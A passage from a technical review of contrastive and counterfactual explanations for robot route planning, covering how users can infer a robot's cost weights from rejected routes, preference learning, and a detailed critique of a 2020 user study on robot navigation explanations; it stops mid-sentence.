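Route planning allows a faster method, because a program can work directly with the cost of each stretch of the map. *Inverse optimization* starts from the route the user wanted and finds the smallest change to the costs that would make it the cheapest. The planner's weights stay the same, although different weights could also make that route win. With c<sub>e</sub> for the present cost of stretch *e* and c′<sub>e</sub> for its changed cost, the problem for route B is:

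minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> |c′<sub>e</sub> − c<sub>e</sub>|

subject to Σ<sub>e in B</sub> c′<sub>e</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>e in P</sub> c′<sub>e</sub> for every other route P

Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, applied this to navigation meshes, maps used in robotics and computer games that divide the ground into polygons. In their tests each polygon was either easy or hard terrain, and a metre of hard terrain usually counted as eight metres of easy terrain. The program looks for the fewest polygons that would have to change type for the user's path to be the best. For example, it might find that two staircases would have to be as easy to cross as flat ground.

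A map has too many routes to list, so the faster of the two methods adds competing routes one at a time. Suppose the program can close doors or clear corridors, and the user asks about B. The program might first close a door on A, which is enough for B to beat A. The planner then finds that E, at $405, is the best route, so the program adds the condition that B must match E too. It could close a second door, but clearing the boxes meets both conditions with a single change, because it lowers B to $400, the same as A and less than E.

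The researchers tested the methods on a model of a university campus in Barcelona, with ten questions whose answers required between 2 and 37 changes. The method that adds rivals one at a time took 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, while solving the whole problem at once took about 60 to 85 seconds. A general search through possible changes took less than half a second when up to 4 changes were enough, but 49 minutes for 14 changes and over an hour for 19 or more. Some questions have no answer of this kind, for example when the user's path is so long that no change of terrain could make it the best one. The program can then offer a similar path that it can explain.

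Brandão and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They recruited 19 people with more than a year's experience of planning algorithms. For each pair of paths, participants guessed which was faster, then saw the correct answer and an explanation. The median participant guessed correctly 80% of the time with explanations that showed a map change, compared with 65% with explanations that gave only the two travel times. Each type of explanation had only 12 or 13 readers, so the gap could be due to chance, but the result suggests that people learn more about a map when they see what causes a difference in travel time than when they see only the times. A third version showed every equally small set of changes, up to 27 of them. The median with this version was 65%, and the researchers suspect that so many alternatives overwhelmed people.

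*Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) applies the method to a map of central London, where the program can change closures, one-way rules, congestion and speed limits. For one shorter path, the explanation was that Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way. The program can also explain why a route avoids a particular place, as in the question about the atrium. In one example, it tried several routes through the place and found an explanation that needed only 4 changes to the map, while explaining why the shortest of those routes was not the best required 11.

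That shorter explanation included the fact that the Strand, a main road, was not closed. Closing it would have made the user's route more competitive, but few drivers would see an open road as a reason to avoid another. Judging explanations by their number of changes treats an improvement to the user's route and an obstacle on a rival route as equally good explanations.

The allowed changes can also reflect what matters to a particular traveller. In *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation*, Vos and Lutz (2026) describe their entry in a competition on routes for wheelchair users in Amsterdam. Their program could change a path's type, width or kerb height. It took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 118.8 for the next-fastest entry, but came fourth for solution quality. Under the rules, the changes only had to make a route nearly identical to the user's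 choice the best one, but the program looked for changes that made the exact route the best, which can require more of them.

Drivers may instead compare today's route with their usual one. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small set of current delays that would make today's route the fastest even if all other roads were clear. In a Seattle example, heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge makes the longer route over I-90 faster. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so the method can count part of a delay. This turns the task into a linear program, and the paper gives an algorithm for solving it on road networks with hundreds of millions of segments. The method can choose only from today's delays, so it would never give a clear road as the reason for a detour.

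## What a rejected alternative reveals about the weights

Boxes in a corridor can explain why route B has more expected collisions than route A, but the robot's willingness to spend another minute to avoid the extra collisions depends on its weights. Although the robot's answer about B leaves out the weights, a listener can infer something about them from its rejection of B.

### One inequality for each rejected route

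The robot takes the route with the lowest total cost, so A costs it no more than any route X that it rejected. With k<sub>j</sub> for the weight on objective *j* and J<sub>j</sub> for a route's expected value on it:

Σ<sub>j</sub> k<sub>j</sub> · J<sub>j</sub>(A) ≤ Σ<sub>j</sub> k<sub>j</sub> · J<sub>j</sub>(X)

Moving everything to one side gives:

Σ<sub>j</sub> k<sub>j</sub> · [J<sub>j</sub>(X) − J<sub>j</sub>(A)] ≥ 0

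The robot reports the bracketed differences when it compares the two routes, so only the weights are unknown. Each rejection therefore gives the listener one linear inequality on the weights.

She can learn only the ratios between the weights, because a robot that put $10 on a second, $2,000 on a collision and $200 on an intrusion point would choose the same routes as this one. She can therefore set the weight on time at $1 a second and express the other two relative to it. Let *c* be the weight on a collision and *i* the weight on an intrusion point.

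*What the robot's choice of A implies about its weights. Constructed for this reference.*

| Rejected route | Extra cost compared with A | Implied inequality |
|---|---|---|
| B | −60 + 0.20c + 3i | 0.20c + 3i ≥ 60 |
| C | 100 − 0.15c | c ≤ 667 |
| D | 90 − 2i | i ≤ 45 |
| E | −25 + 0.05c + i | 0.05c + i ≥ 25 |

On a graph of *c* against *i*, the limits from C and D leave a rectangle. The robot's rejection of B cuts off the corner where both weights are low, which leaves 90% of the rectangle. If the robot names E instead of B, the listener can cut off a larger corner, which leaves 79%. These percentages treat all pairs of weights in the rectangle as equally likely, for convenience. But E is more informative than B on any scale because, as noted earlier, anyone who prefers B to A also prefers E to A, so rejecting E rules out every pair of weights that rejecting B does.

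The choice to reject E was closer than the choice to reject B, since even a robot that cared little about collisions and intrusion might reject B. Requiring a large improvement avoids the near-identical alternatives that Sukkerd and colleagues warn against, but it makes the planner present B as the alternative, and the listener learns less about the weights from B.

Even all four rejections together leave a wide range of possible weights. The two other robots that gave the same answer about B have very different weights. One puts $10 on a collision and $30 on an intrusion point, and the other puts $600 and $5. Both sets of weights satisfy every inequality in the table, so hearing about all five routes would not help a user tell the two robots apart.

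Other trips can settle this. Suppose that on another day the robot takes a route that is 30 seconds longer, and the only benefit is 0.20 fewer expected collisions. Then 0.20c ≥ 30, so its cost per collision must be at least $150, which rules out the robot whose cost is $10.

### Switching points

If a listener knows one of the two weights, she can work out the value of the other at which the robot's preference would reverse. Suppose a collision costs $200. Plan B saves $60 of time but its extra collisions cost $40, so its three extra intrusion points must cost at least $20 in total to cancel the remaining savings. The robot would therefore prefer B to A if an intrusion point cost less than about $6.70.

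However, the robot might not take B, because E beats A when the weight is below $15 a point and beats B when it is above $2.50. At $5 a point, for example, A costs $355, B $350 and E $345. A robot that said "I would take B if I valued an intrusion point at less than $6.70" would be wrong, although "I would prefer B to A" would be right.

A comparison may also have no switching point for one of the weights. With intrusion weighted at $20 a point, B's extra intrusion alone costs as much as the minute it saves is worth, so no positive weight on collisions would make the robot prefer B. A user who already knows the weight on intrusion therefore learns nothing about the weight on collisions from the rejection of B, though she would learn from the rejection of E that it is at least $100 per collision.

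### Stating the weights outright

The robot could state that it weights a second at $1, a collision at $200 and an intrusion point at $20. The user who would weight an intrusion point at $50 would then see at once that she disagrees with the robot, which she cannot see from the comparison with B.

Researchers disagree about how well people can use such numbers. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can be hard to work out the best behaviour from numerical weights, especially when there are many objectives or vague ones, such as aggressiveness in driving. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many explanation techniques in experiments with people. Giving the information directly was effective at every level of complexity, though full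 or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. In complex settings, simplified descriptions of the weights reduced the workload and improved people's ratings. The experiments assessed how well people understood what the robot valued, which is easier than using those values to find the best route through a building.

The numbers also need meaningful units. Wohlrab and colleagues give a small example in which a robot can take a short path through private and semi-private locations or a longer one that disturbs nobody. Their planner divides each value by the worst value on that objective before applying the weights, so all values run from 0 to 1. With a weight of one third on each objective, the robot takes the longer path. Although these weights are equal, they make one point of intrusiveness worth 1.33 units of travel time. If the worst path had 6 points instead of 3, the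 same weights would make each point worth half as much. A weight of "$20 a point" avoids this problem, though the listener still has to know how points are assigned.

Stating the weights is therefore most useful to someone who will supervise the robot on many trips, knows her own priorities in the same units and has only a few objectives to consider. A comparison is more useful to someone judging a single trip, since she could not learn from the weights alone that D exists. It also suits people who have never thought about what an intrusion point is worth to them, because they can consider whether saving a minute justifies disturbing two private offices. The robot can combine the two approaches by comparing the routes and stating the switching point.

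### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer weights from choices. Usually a robot watches a person and infers what the person values, but the mathematics is the same when a person watches a robot. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that an observed policy is optimal under exactly the weights that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this set of weights the policy's *behavioral equivalence class*. The region left by the table above is the equivalence class of A when the five routes are the only options.

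Many different weights can usually explain the same behavior, as the two robots show. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the problem of inferring weights from behavior ill-posed for this reason. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines observations from several environments and keeps only the weights consistent with all of them. The robot's 30-second detour narrows the weights in the same way.

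Lee and colleagues use these inequalities to choose what a robot should show people. In their example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. A person who sees this might expect the robot to make much longer detours too, so the robot also shows a case in which it drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour. This puts an upper limit on the mud penalty, whose true value is three steps. Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is by fixing the overall size of the weights and calculating how much of the space of possible weights remains. A demonstration is more informative if it leaves less of that space.

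An observer learns different things from a demonstration depending on which alternatives she imagines. Standard methods generate alternatives by changing one action at a time and then continuing with the best policy, so the robot in an alternative may avoid one patch of mud and then drive through another. Lee and colleagues point out that people are more likely to imagine a detour around all the mud. A contrastive explanation removes the uncertainty about which alternative to consider by naming it and giving its values.

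The listener still has to infer the weights herself. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found that participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning were best at predicting a robot's actions.

### Testing whether the weights suit a person

A user may not need to know the robot's weights if she can check that they lead to the plans she wants. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare such a check to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned with a person in a given environment if every policy optimal under the robot's weights is also optimal under the person's, even if the two sets of weights differ.

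For the user with $50 on an intrusion point, the best route is D. In the five-route example, two questions are enough to test any robot that minimises a weighted sum of the same objectives:

- Does it prefer D to A? This requires i > 45.
- Does it prefer D to C? This requires 0.15c < 10 + 2i.

If the answer to both questions is yes for a robot, it also prefers D to B and E, so it will take D. This is true of a robot that puts $300 on a collision and $60 on an intrusion point, although neither number matches hers. For the robot in the example, the answer to the first question is no, and the robot reveals this by telling her that it decided against D.

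The inequalities here are strict to rule out ties. At exactly $45 a point, the robot ranks A and D equally, so it might take either. A robot with all its weights at zero would rank every route equally, so its weights are consistent with choosing D but don't guarantee that it will.

Brown and colleagues proved that such tests can establish exact alignment if the person can ask for the robot's weights or for its preferences between whole trajectories. If she can only ask which action it would take in a given state, no test can establish this with certainty. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one test was perfectly accurate using only 6 of the 100 comparisons collected. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy reached 72%.

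A robot that passes a test in one building may still choose badly in another, where different routes set different limits on the weights. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially constructed environments are enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states, but only if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it.

### When the inference goes wrong

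All these inferences assume that the robot found the route with the lowest weighted sum of the objectives it reported.

A planner that stops at a good enough plan violates this assumption. Suppose it accepts any route within $10 of the best and returns E, at $405, instead of A. A listener who thinks E is the robot's best route would conclude that 0.05c + i is at most 25. It is 30 under the robot's actual weights, so she would have ruled those weights out.

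If she knows about the $10 margin, she can loosen each inequality by that amount. The rejection of E then implies only that 0.05c + i ≥ 15. This rules out 7.5% of the original rectangle, compared with 6.9% for B, so the close comparison loses almost all its advantage. Brown and colleagues deal with approximate planners similarly, by excluding from the test any pair of trajectories whose estimated values are too close.

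The robot may also follow a rule that no weighted sum can express. For example, it might price a collision at $50 and an intrusion point at $5, but be forbidden to exceed 3 intrusion points. That rule excludes B and E, so the robot chooses A. If it explains that B's extra collisions and intrusion are "not worth" a minute, the listener will infer that they cost at least $60. They actually cost $25, and the robot would have chosen B without the rule.

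Sometimes the inequalities contradict one another, and the listener can then tell that the robot is not minimising a weighted sum of these objectives. Suppose a robot took the route described earlier that is not optimal under any weights, with 260 seconds, 0.35 expected collisions and 5 intrusion points. Its rejection of B would imply 0.05c + i ≥ 20, and its rejection of E would imply 0.10c + i ≤ 15, but no positive weights satisfy both.

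There is no such warning when the robot leaves out an objective. Suppose B passes people who are recording music, and the robot adds $50 for the noise without mentioning it. Its rejection of B then shows only that 0.20c + 3i ≥ 10. A listener who doesn't know about the noise may overestimate the weight the robot gives to collisions and privacy.

### Correcting the robot

The same inequality can carry information from the user to the robot. Suppose she puts $1 on a second, $50 on a collision and $5 on an intrusion point. B costs her $290 and A $325. When she hears that the robot rejected B, she replies that she would have taken it. With *c* and *i* now standing for her weights, the robot learns that:

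0.20c + 3i ≤ 60

The robot learns much more about her weights from her objection than it would have from her agreement. If it had assumed that her weights lay in the same rectangle as before, her objection would have ruled out 90% of that rectangle, and her agreement only 10%.

The robot's own weights, $200 and $20, do not fit her answer. Either lowering the weight on intrusion to $6 or halving both weights would make them fit. To learn more, the robot can ask her to choose between B and E. She chooses B because E costs her $307.50, and her choice implies that 0.15c + 2i ≤ 35. B is the best of the five routes for every pair of weights that satisfies this inequality, so the robot can stop asking, even though it has not determined her weights.

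Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, call a set of weights that lead to the same path an *equivalence region*. Trying to learn the exact weights can be inefficient because different weights may produce the same behaviour, as *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) also notes. The regions have different boundaries on a new trip, so the robot may have to ask the user again.

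Wilde and colleagues tested this kind of correction with people setting traffic rules for a robot in a simulated industrial facility. Participants drew one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map. The system then showed them the current best path beside one that broke some of the rules, and asked which they preferred. It gave each rule a weight in units of time, so each answer produced an inequality like those above. Nearly all participants accepted some of the alternatives. Within 20 choices, the robot's performance, measured by task time, improved by 14% on average. It improved most for people whose original rules had slowed the robot most. Wilde and colleagues suggest that people may not realise how much their rules slow the robot until they see an alternative.

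If the robot treats answers as strict inequalities, one careless answer can make it permanently discard the user's real weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) instead lowers the probability of the weights that conflict with an answer. The method performed well in simulations, but the paper leaves tests with users to future work.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that the user can also correct the robot more efficiently if she knows where it has misunderstood her. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a way for the robot to tell her. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't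 care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

The robot measures how much each objective varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulations where the objective did or did not matter, to identify objectives that the person probably neglected. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks the person to demonstrate the task again with that in mind. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, such requests helped the robot recover people's preferences better than random requests or passive data collection. But the method can't discover an objective that the designer left off the robot's list.

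### Showing plans or asking about preferences

Instead of showing routes, the robot could ask the user what she cares about before it plans. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, compared the two approaches for language-model agents that plan trips. People often state a preference as a fixed limit, such as a minimum restaurant rating, although they would accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper. In the task, called ReSHAPE, the agent had to revise the request so that it covered the plans the user would accept. It could request feedback ten times, each time as an answer to a question or a reaction to a plan.

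Showing users plans outside their original request worked better than asking them questions. The researchers scored each revised request from 0 to 100 by how well the plans it allowed matched the acceptable ones. Across 88 travel requests, agents using Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 15.0 when they showed plans one at a time and 5.3 when they asked questions, a difference of 9.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 11.2 points. When a separate planner used the Gemini agents' revised requests, the user accepted its plan in 35% of cases after showing and 22% after asking. Gemini agents that could freely mix showing and asking did about as well as those that only showed plans, with acceptance rates of 31% to 36%.

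One request was for a three-day trip from Newark to Savannah, with restaurants that listed at most two cuisines on average. The user cared little about the number of cuisines and a great deal about meal prices, which the request didn't mention. The agent that asked questions used all ten of its questions without changing anything. The agent that showed plans found that the user would accept restaurants with more cuisines, and the planner then produced an acceptable trip.

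The users in these experiments were simulated. Each had a hidden formula that scored every plan, and a language model put the resulting preferences into words. To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students to choose between plans on behalf of a described traveller. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time. Because the students disagreed with one another, no fixed set of answers could have matched more often. This supports the simulated user's choices between pairs of plans, but the students never talked with an agent, and they were choosing for someone else. Real users may also change their minds as they see more options.

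The simulated users' preferences did not follow a simple weighted sum either. Each user had one condition that nothing could outweigh, and a penalty for overspending that was tiny at 10% over budget and severe at double the budget. A robot that turned such a user's reactions into linear inequalities could get her weights wrong, just as a listener can misjudge the weights of a robot with a fixed limit on intrusion.

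The comparison also put asking at a disadvantage because the agents could ask about only one attribute at a time, and only whether the user cared about it or which direction she preferred. They could not ask about a tradeoff, so the study did not test questions such as "How many seconds would you give up to keep the robot out of one private office?"

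## Testing understanding: the 2020 robot navigation study

In principle, a listener can infer much about a robot's weights from the routes it rejects. The user study by Sukkerd and colleagues gives only indirect evidence that people do so. Participants judged whether a robot's route was the best for a person with given preferences, and those who saw contrastive explanations judged much better than those who did not. But participants did not have to describe the robot's weights and could do well without thinking about them.

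### The task

Each participant imagined sending a robot to deliver a package in an office building. The researchers gave participants a *cost profile*, which listed a dollar amount per unit of each objective (for example, $1 per second of travel time), and told them to treat it as their own preferences. Participants did not know whether the robot used the same cost profile.

In each scenario, participants saw a map with the robot's plan drawn on it, along with the plan's travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The control group had only this information. The other group also saw one to three alternatives, depending on how many objectives another plan could improve, with the robot's reason for rejecting each. Participants in both groups then judged whether the robot's plan was the best available for the cost profile and rated their confidence in that answer from 0 (not at all)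 to 4 (completely).

The study used 16 cost profiles with three scenarios each, 48 in all. In half of the scenarios, the robot's plan was the best one for the profile. The other half were *misaligned scenarios*, in which the researchers drew a different set of weights at random and gave the participant the best plan under those weights. Every map had the same network of locations, but the obstacles and private areas were in different places. Each participant worked with one profile, and both groups received the same scenarios in the same order.

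### The participants

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. All were in the United States or Canada, had completed more than 50,000 jobs with an approval rate above 97%, and had passed a test on applying a cost profile to a plan.

The researchers included two checks. Participants had to give the total cost of the robot's plan in every scenario, and could use a calculator. They also faced an extra, easy scenario in which the robot's plan was either the only sensible one or a very bad one. Seven people failed these checks, which left 49 in the control group and 50 in the group given explanations. Together they gave 297 answers, about six per item.

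Because of the checks, few of the wrong answers probably came from people who misunderstood the profile. But the checks also mean that the results apply to people who are comfortable with this kind of arithmetic, and many are not. In *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*, Nilsson (2023) gave seven people 45 seconds per task to find the best route on a very simple map. Six had trouble with the math, although most worked in technology or were studying it.

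### Odds and probabilities

Sukkerd and colleagues analysed the answers with a regression that accounts for differences in participants' ability and item difficulty. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12).

In their discussion, the researchers mistakenly restate this as participants being "3.8 times more likely to be correct", and Garlan's slides repeat the phrase. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Multiplying any probability above about 26% by 3.8 gives more than 100%, so if explanations made people 3.8 times as likely to be right, nobody in the control group could have been right more than about 26% of the time, even though tossing a coin would make them right about half the time.

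Medical researchers know the mistake well. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes an arthritis drug that helped 59% of patients, compared with 26% of those on a placebo. The published odds ratio was 4.0, but patients on the drug were only 2.2 times as likely to improve. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns that readers tend to mistake odds for probabilities even when researchers word the result carefully.

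The published coefficients make it possible to estimate the probabilities. The regression adds up a score *L* for each situation and converts it into a probability *p*:

L = 0.75 + 1.34 (if the participant has explanations) − 1.01 (if the scenario is misaligned)

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−L</sup>)

*Estimated probability of a correct answer, for a typical participant and a typical item. Calculated from the coefficients in the 2020 paper.*

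| Scenario | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | L = 0.75, p = 68% | L = 0.75 + 1.34 = 2.09, p = 89% |
| Misaligned | L = 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, p = 44% | L = 0.75 + 1.34 − 1.01 = 1.08, p = 75% |

A typical participant was therefore about 1.3 times as likely to be right with explanations as without them in aligned scenarios, and 1.7 times as likely in misaligned ones. These are still large improvements, given that the explanations added just a few sentences and some extra routes on a map.

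The estimates are rough. If the control group's figures are taken as exact, the confidence interval for the odds gives the group that saw explanations an accuracy of 81% to 94% in aligned scenarios and 61% to 85% in misaligned ones. Items also varied in difficulty. Without explanations, a typical participant would be right about 31% of the time on misaligned items one standard deviation harder than usual, and about 57% of the time on those one standard deviation easier. Averaged over all participants and items, the four probabilities move slightly towards 50%, to about 67% without explanations and 87% with them in aligned scenarios, and 44% and 73% in misaligned ones.

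In the table, the gain from explanations is 31 percentage points in misaligned scenarios, where the robot's weights are wrong for the user, and 21 in aligned ones. This difference is not evidence that explanations help more in misaligned scenarios, because the regression assumes that they multiply the odds by the same amount in both. The gain is smaller in aligned scenarios because they start at 68% rather than 44%, which leaves less room for improvement. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the effect on the odds depended on the type of scenario and found no significant evidence that it did, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

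### Confidence, and the people who were still wrong

Explanations raised average confidence by 0.42 points, from 2.83 to 3.25 on the 0-to-4 scale, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.74. Confidence was only 0.01 points lower in misaligned scenarios than in aligned ones. Participants without explanations were therefore about as confident in misaligned scenarios, where they were usually wrong, as in aligned ones, where they were usually right. Confidence varied from person to person but hardly depended on the particular item.

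The third measure combines the other two. The score is the participant's confidence if the answer is correct and the negative of that if it is wrong, so scores run from −4 to 4. Explanations raised the average score by 1.72 points, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.42. In misaligned scenarios, the average rose from −0.24 to 1.48.

Almost all of this gain must come from more accurate answers. If confidence had risen by 0.42 while accuracy stayed the same, the average score would have risen by about 0.15 in aligned scenarios and fallen slightly in misaligned ones, because people would have been more confident in their wrong answers.

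Even with explanations, 27% of the answers in misaligned scenarios were wrong. The paper doesn't report confidence separately for these answers, but its averages allow a rough estimate. A wrong answer is scored as the negative of its confidence rating, so its score is lower than the rating by twice the rating's value. Average confidence was 3.24 and the average score was 1.48, a gap of 1.76. Dividing half of that gap, 0.88, by the 27% of answers that were wrong gives an average confidence of about 3.3 for those answers. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives no reason to think that the people who wrongly accepted the robot's plan had doubts about it.

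### Agreeing with the robot

A chart in Garlan's slides, headed "Potential Overtrust When Unexplained", compares the control group's answers with the correct ones. Without explanations, participants tended to agree that the robot's plan was the best.

Without explanations, people's agreement depended little on the plan. A typical participant had an estimated 68% chance of accepting the plan when it was the best one and 56% when it was not. With explanations, the figures were 89% and 25%. People accepted more of the good plans as well as fewer of the bad ones, so explanations did not just make them more suspicious of the robot.

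A tendency to answer "yes" could also explain the lower accuracy in misaligned scenarios, where the correct answer was "no", even if both kinds of scenario were equally hard. Sukkerd and colleagues take the lower accuracy to mean that it is harder to recognise a plan as the wrong one.

"Overtrust" may not be the right word for this tendency. A participant who studies the map, finds no better route and answers "yes" may have no particular trust in the robot and may just not have looked far enough. The researchers could have tested this by telling some participants that the plan came from a careless stranger. If those participants had accepted it just as often, trust in the robot would not be the reason.

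### Answering without the robot's weights

Sukkerd and colleagues use the judgment as a stand-in for understanding, arguing that a correct answer requires the participant to understand how the robot reasons about its objectives. But a user can judge a plan by her own weights without knowing the robot's.

A participant with explanations could work out the cost of every route shown, then answer "no" if any alternative is cheaper than the robot's plan and "yes" otherwise. For example, suppose the robot shows routes B, C and D to the user who assigns a cost of $50 to an intrusion point. They cost her $620, $560 and $480, while the robot's plan, A, costs her $490. D is cheaper, so she answers "no". She can reach this answer without knowing how the robot chose A.

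Participants practiced this method in every scenario, because they had to calculate the total cost of the robot's plan as a check on their understanding. Those who were given explanations then only had to repeat the calculation for the alternatives.

Under this rule, "no" is always correct, because a cheaper route proves that the robot's plan is not the best, but "yes" can be wrong if the better route is one the robot didn't show. This happens with route E for the user who prices an intrusion point at $10. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would therefore make mistakes only in misaligned scenarios. The participants with explanations did make more mistakes there, but this doesn't show that they used the rule, because the control group did too. The paper does not report in how many of the 24 misaligned scenarios the robot showed an alternative that was better for the participant. That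 number is the most misaligned scenarios a participant could have got right by pricing alone.

Participants were not asked which objective mattered most to the robot, how many seconds of delay it would accept to avoid a collision, or what it would do in another building. Some may have learned a lot about the robot's weights, but the study did not measure this.

The study also can't show which part of the explanation helped. The group with explanations saw extra routes, their values, and the robot's statement that the gains were "not worth" the losses. No group saw the routes and values without the statement, so they alone may account for all of the improvement. The statement might even have done some harm, since in a misaligned scenario the robot may tell the participant that a trade is not worth making when her own profile implies that it is.

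### Assigned preferences and a robot on a map

Assigning preferences gave every item a correct answer. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020), which reports a small study of a different planning tool, explains why researchers who recruit online tend to assign preferences. In many fields only experts have real preferences about plans, and experts are hard to recruit. The differences between plans would mean nothing to participants without preferences. Assigned preferences also let researchers pay people more for finding better plans. But the paper acknowledges that assigning preferences contradicts its own assumption that people's preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit into a formula.

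The 2020 navigation study has the same problem. Few people could say how many dollars a point of intrusiveness is worth to them, and without that figure they can't price the alternatives. Explanations might then help less than they did in the study. But if seeing a concrete tradeoff helps people decide what they want, explanations might also help in a way the study could not detect.

Researchers can let participants use their own preferences. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), people chose between paths that differed in travel time, the number of sick people nearby, how sick they were, and the chance of being coughed at. Afterwards, they stated in percentages how much each of the four factors had affected their choices. A study of explanations could similarly have people choose among all the routes on a small map, then check whether an explanation that shows only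 some of those routes leads to the same choice.

In the 2020 study, the robot appeared only as a line on a map. Nobody waited for a package or had a robot drive through their office, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the participant outside the study. People might check a plan more carefully if they had to live with it, or less carefully if they were busy. Each participant also judged only three plans apart from the easy one, so the study offers no evidence about people who use a robot every day and gradually learn what to expect of it.

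### Follow-ups since 2020

Nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest follow-up is Nilsson's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which uses the same three objectives and takes its maps from the Carnegie Mellon group's public repository. Nilsson built a web tool in which the user sets the weights. It shows the best route for those weights beside the best route for each single objective, lists each route's values for the three objectives, and explains in a sentence or two why the planner did not simply choose the route that is best for the objective with the highest weight.

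Seven people worked out a route by hand and then checked it with the tool while thinking aloud. Without the tool, they could not satisfactorily explain why a route was the best unless only one objective counted. Their explanations improved with each task they did with the tool. All seven named the list of costs among their favourite features.

The evidence is too weak to support Nilsson's statement that the tool's success "confirms" the claim by Sukkerd and colleagues that contrastive explanations help people understand complex systems. The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from practice. Nilsson recruited participants from existing contacts, and four of the seven had also taken part in the earlier interviews that produced the feature ideas. The participants also typed in the weights themselves, so the thesis does not test whether people can infer weights they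 don't know.

Within the original group, Wohlrab and colleagues continued the work on tradeoffs but evaluated their method without participants. In 2021, Garlan planned to test answers to users' own "why not?" questions, but no results seem to have appeared.

### A direct test of the weights

Researchers could test whether explanations teach people a robot's weights by asking them to predict what the robot will do somewhere new. Lee and colleagues tested demonstrations this way. They told participants a robot's objectives but not their weights, let them watch it act, and then asked them to predict its behaviour in new environments. The same approach would work for contrastive explanations, with participants randomly assigned to four groups.

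*A proposed design. Everyone learns that the robot has three objectives and takes the route with the lowest weighted total.*

| Group | What participants see on each training map |
|---|---|
| Route only | The robot's route and its values |
| Routes without reasons | The same, plus the alternatives and their values |
| Full explanation | The same alternatives, plus the robot's statement that they are "not worth it" |
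| Stated weights | The robot's route, its values and the weights |

The second and third groups have the same information about the weights, since anyone who knows how the robot chooses can infer that it rejected the other routes. Comparing them would show whether the robot's statement prompts people to make that inference. The fourth group shows how well people can predict the robot when they don't have to infer anything.

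After the training maps, the researchers would take away the explanations and show participants six new maps, each with several routes and their values. Participants would pick the route they expect the robot to take. They would not receive a cost profile, so they would have to judge the routes using only what they had learned about the robot. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) also tested people in six unseen environments, two each of low, medium and high difficulty.

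The new maps need careful design, because the training may leave many sets of weights possible. Suppose participants have learned three things about the robot with weights of $1, $200 and $20:

- It refused to save 30 seconds at the price of 0.20 more expected collisions, so those collisions cost it at least $30.
- It refused to save 18 seconds at the price of one more intrusion point, so a point costs it at least $18.
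- It refused to spend 90 more seconds to avoid two intrusion points, so a point costs it at most $45.

A new map might have a shortcut that saves 40 seconds but adds 0.20 expected collisions and one intrusion point. The robot will refuse it because the losses are at least $48. Another shortcut might save 60 seconds and add only one intrusion point. The robot will take it because the loss is at most $45. Participants have never seen either trade, but they can work out both answers. A shortcut that saves 30 seconds and adds one point would be a bad test item for the first three groups, because they can't tell from the training whether a point costs the robot more or less than $30.

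Participants may also predict what they would do themselves instead of what the robot would do. Narayan guarded against this by disguising the objectives, showing participants yellow squares instead of mud and green hexagons instead of recharge stations. In a study of contrastive explanations, this disguise would remove the ordinary words whose effect the researchers want to test. They could instead keep the words and give different participants robots with very different weights, including some robots with little weight on collisions or privacy. Participants who relied on their own preferences would then be right about some robots and wrong about others.

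The simplest score is the share of correct predictions, but this treats a near miss like a bad mistake. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah propose a score based on *regret*, which is how much worse a person's answer is than the best one by the robot's own weights. They divide the regret by the reward of the best answer and subtract the result from 1. This assumes that rewards are positive. When a planner minimises costs, the rewards are negative, and a worse route would score above 1. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst routes on the map avoids the problem:

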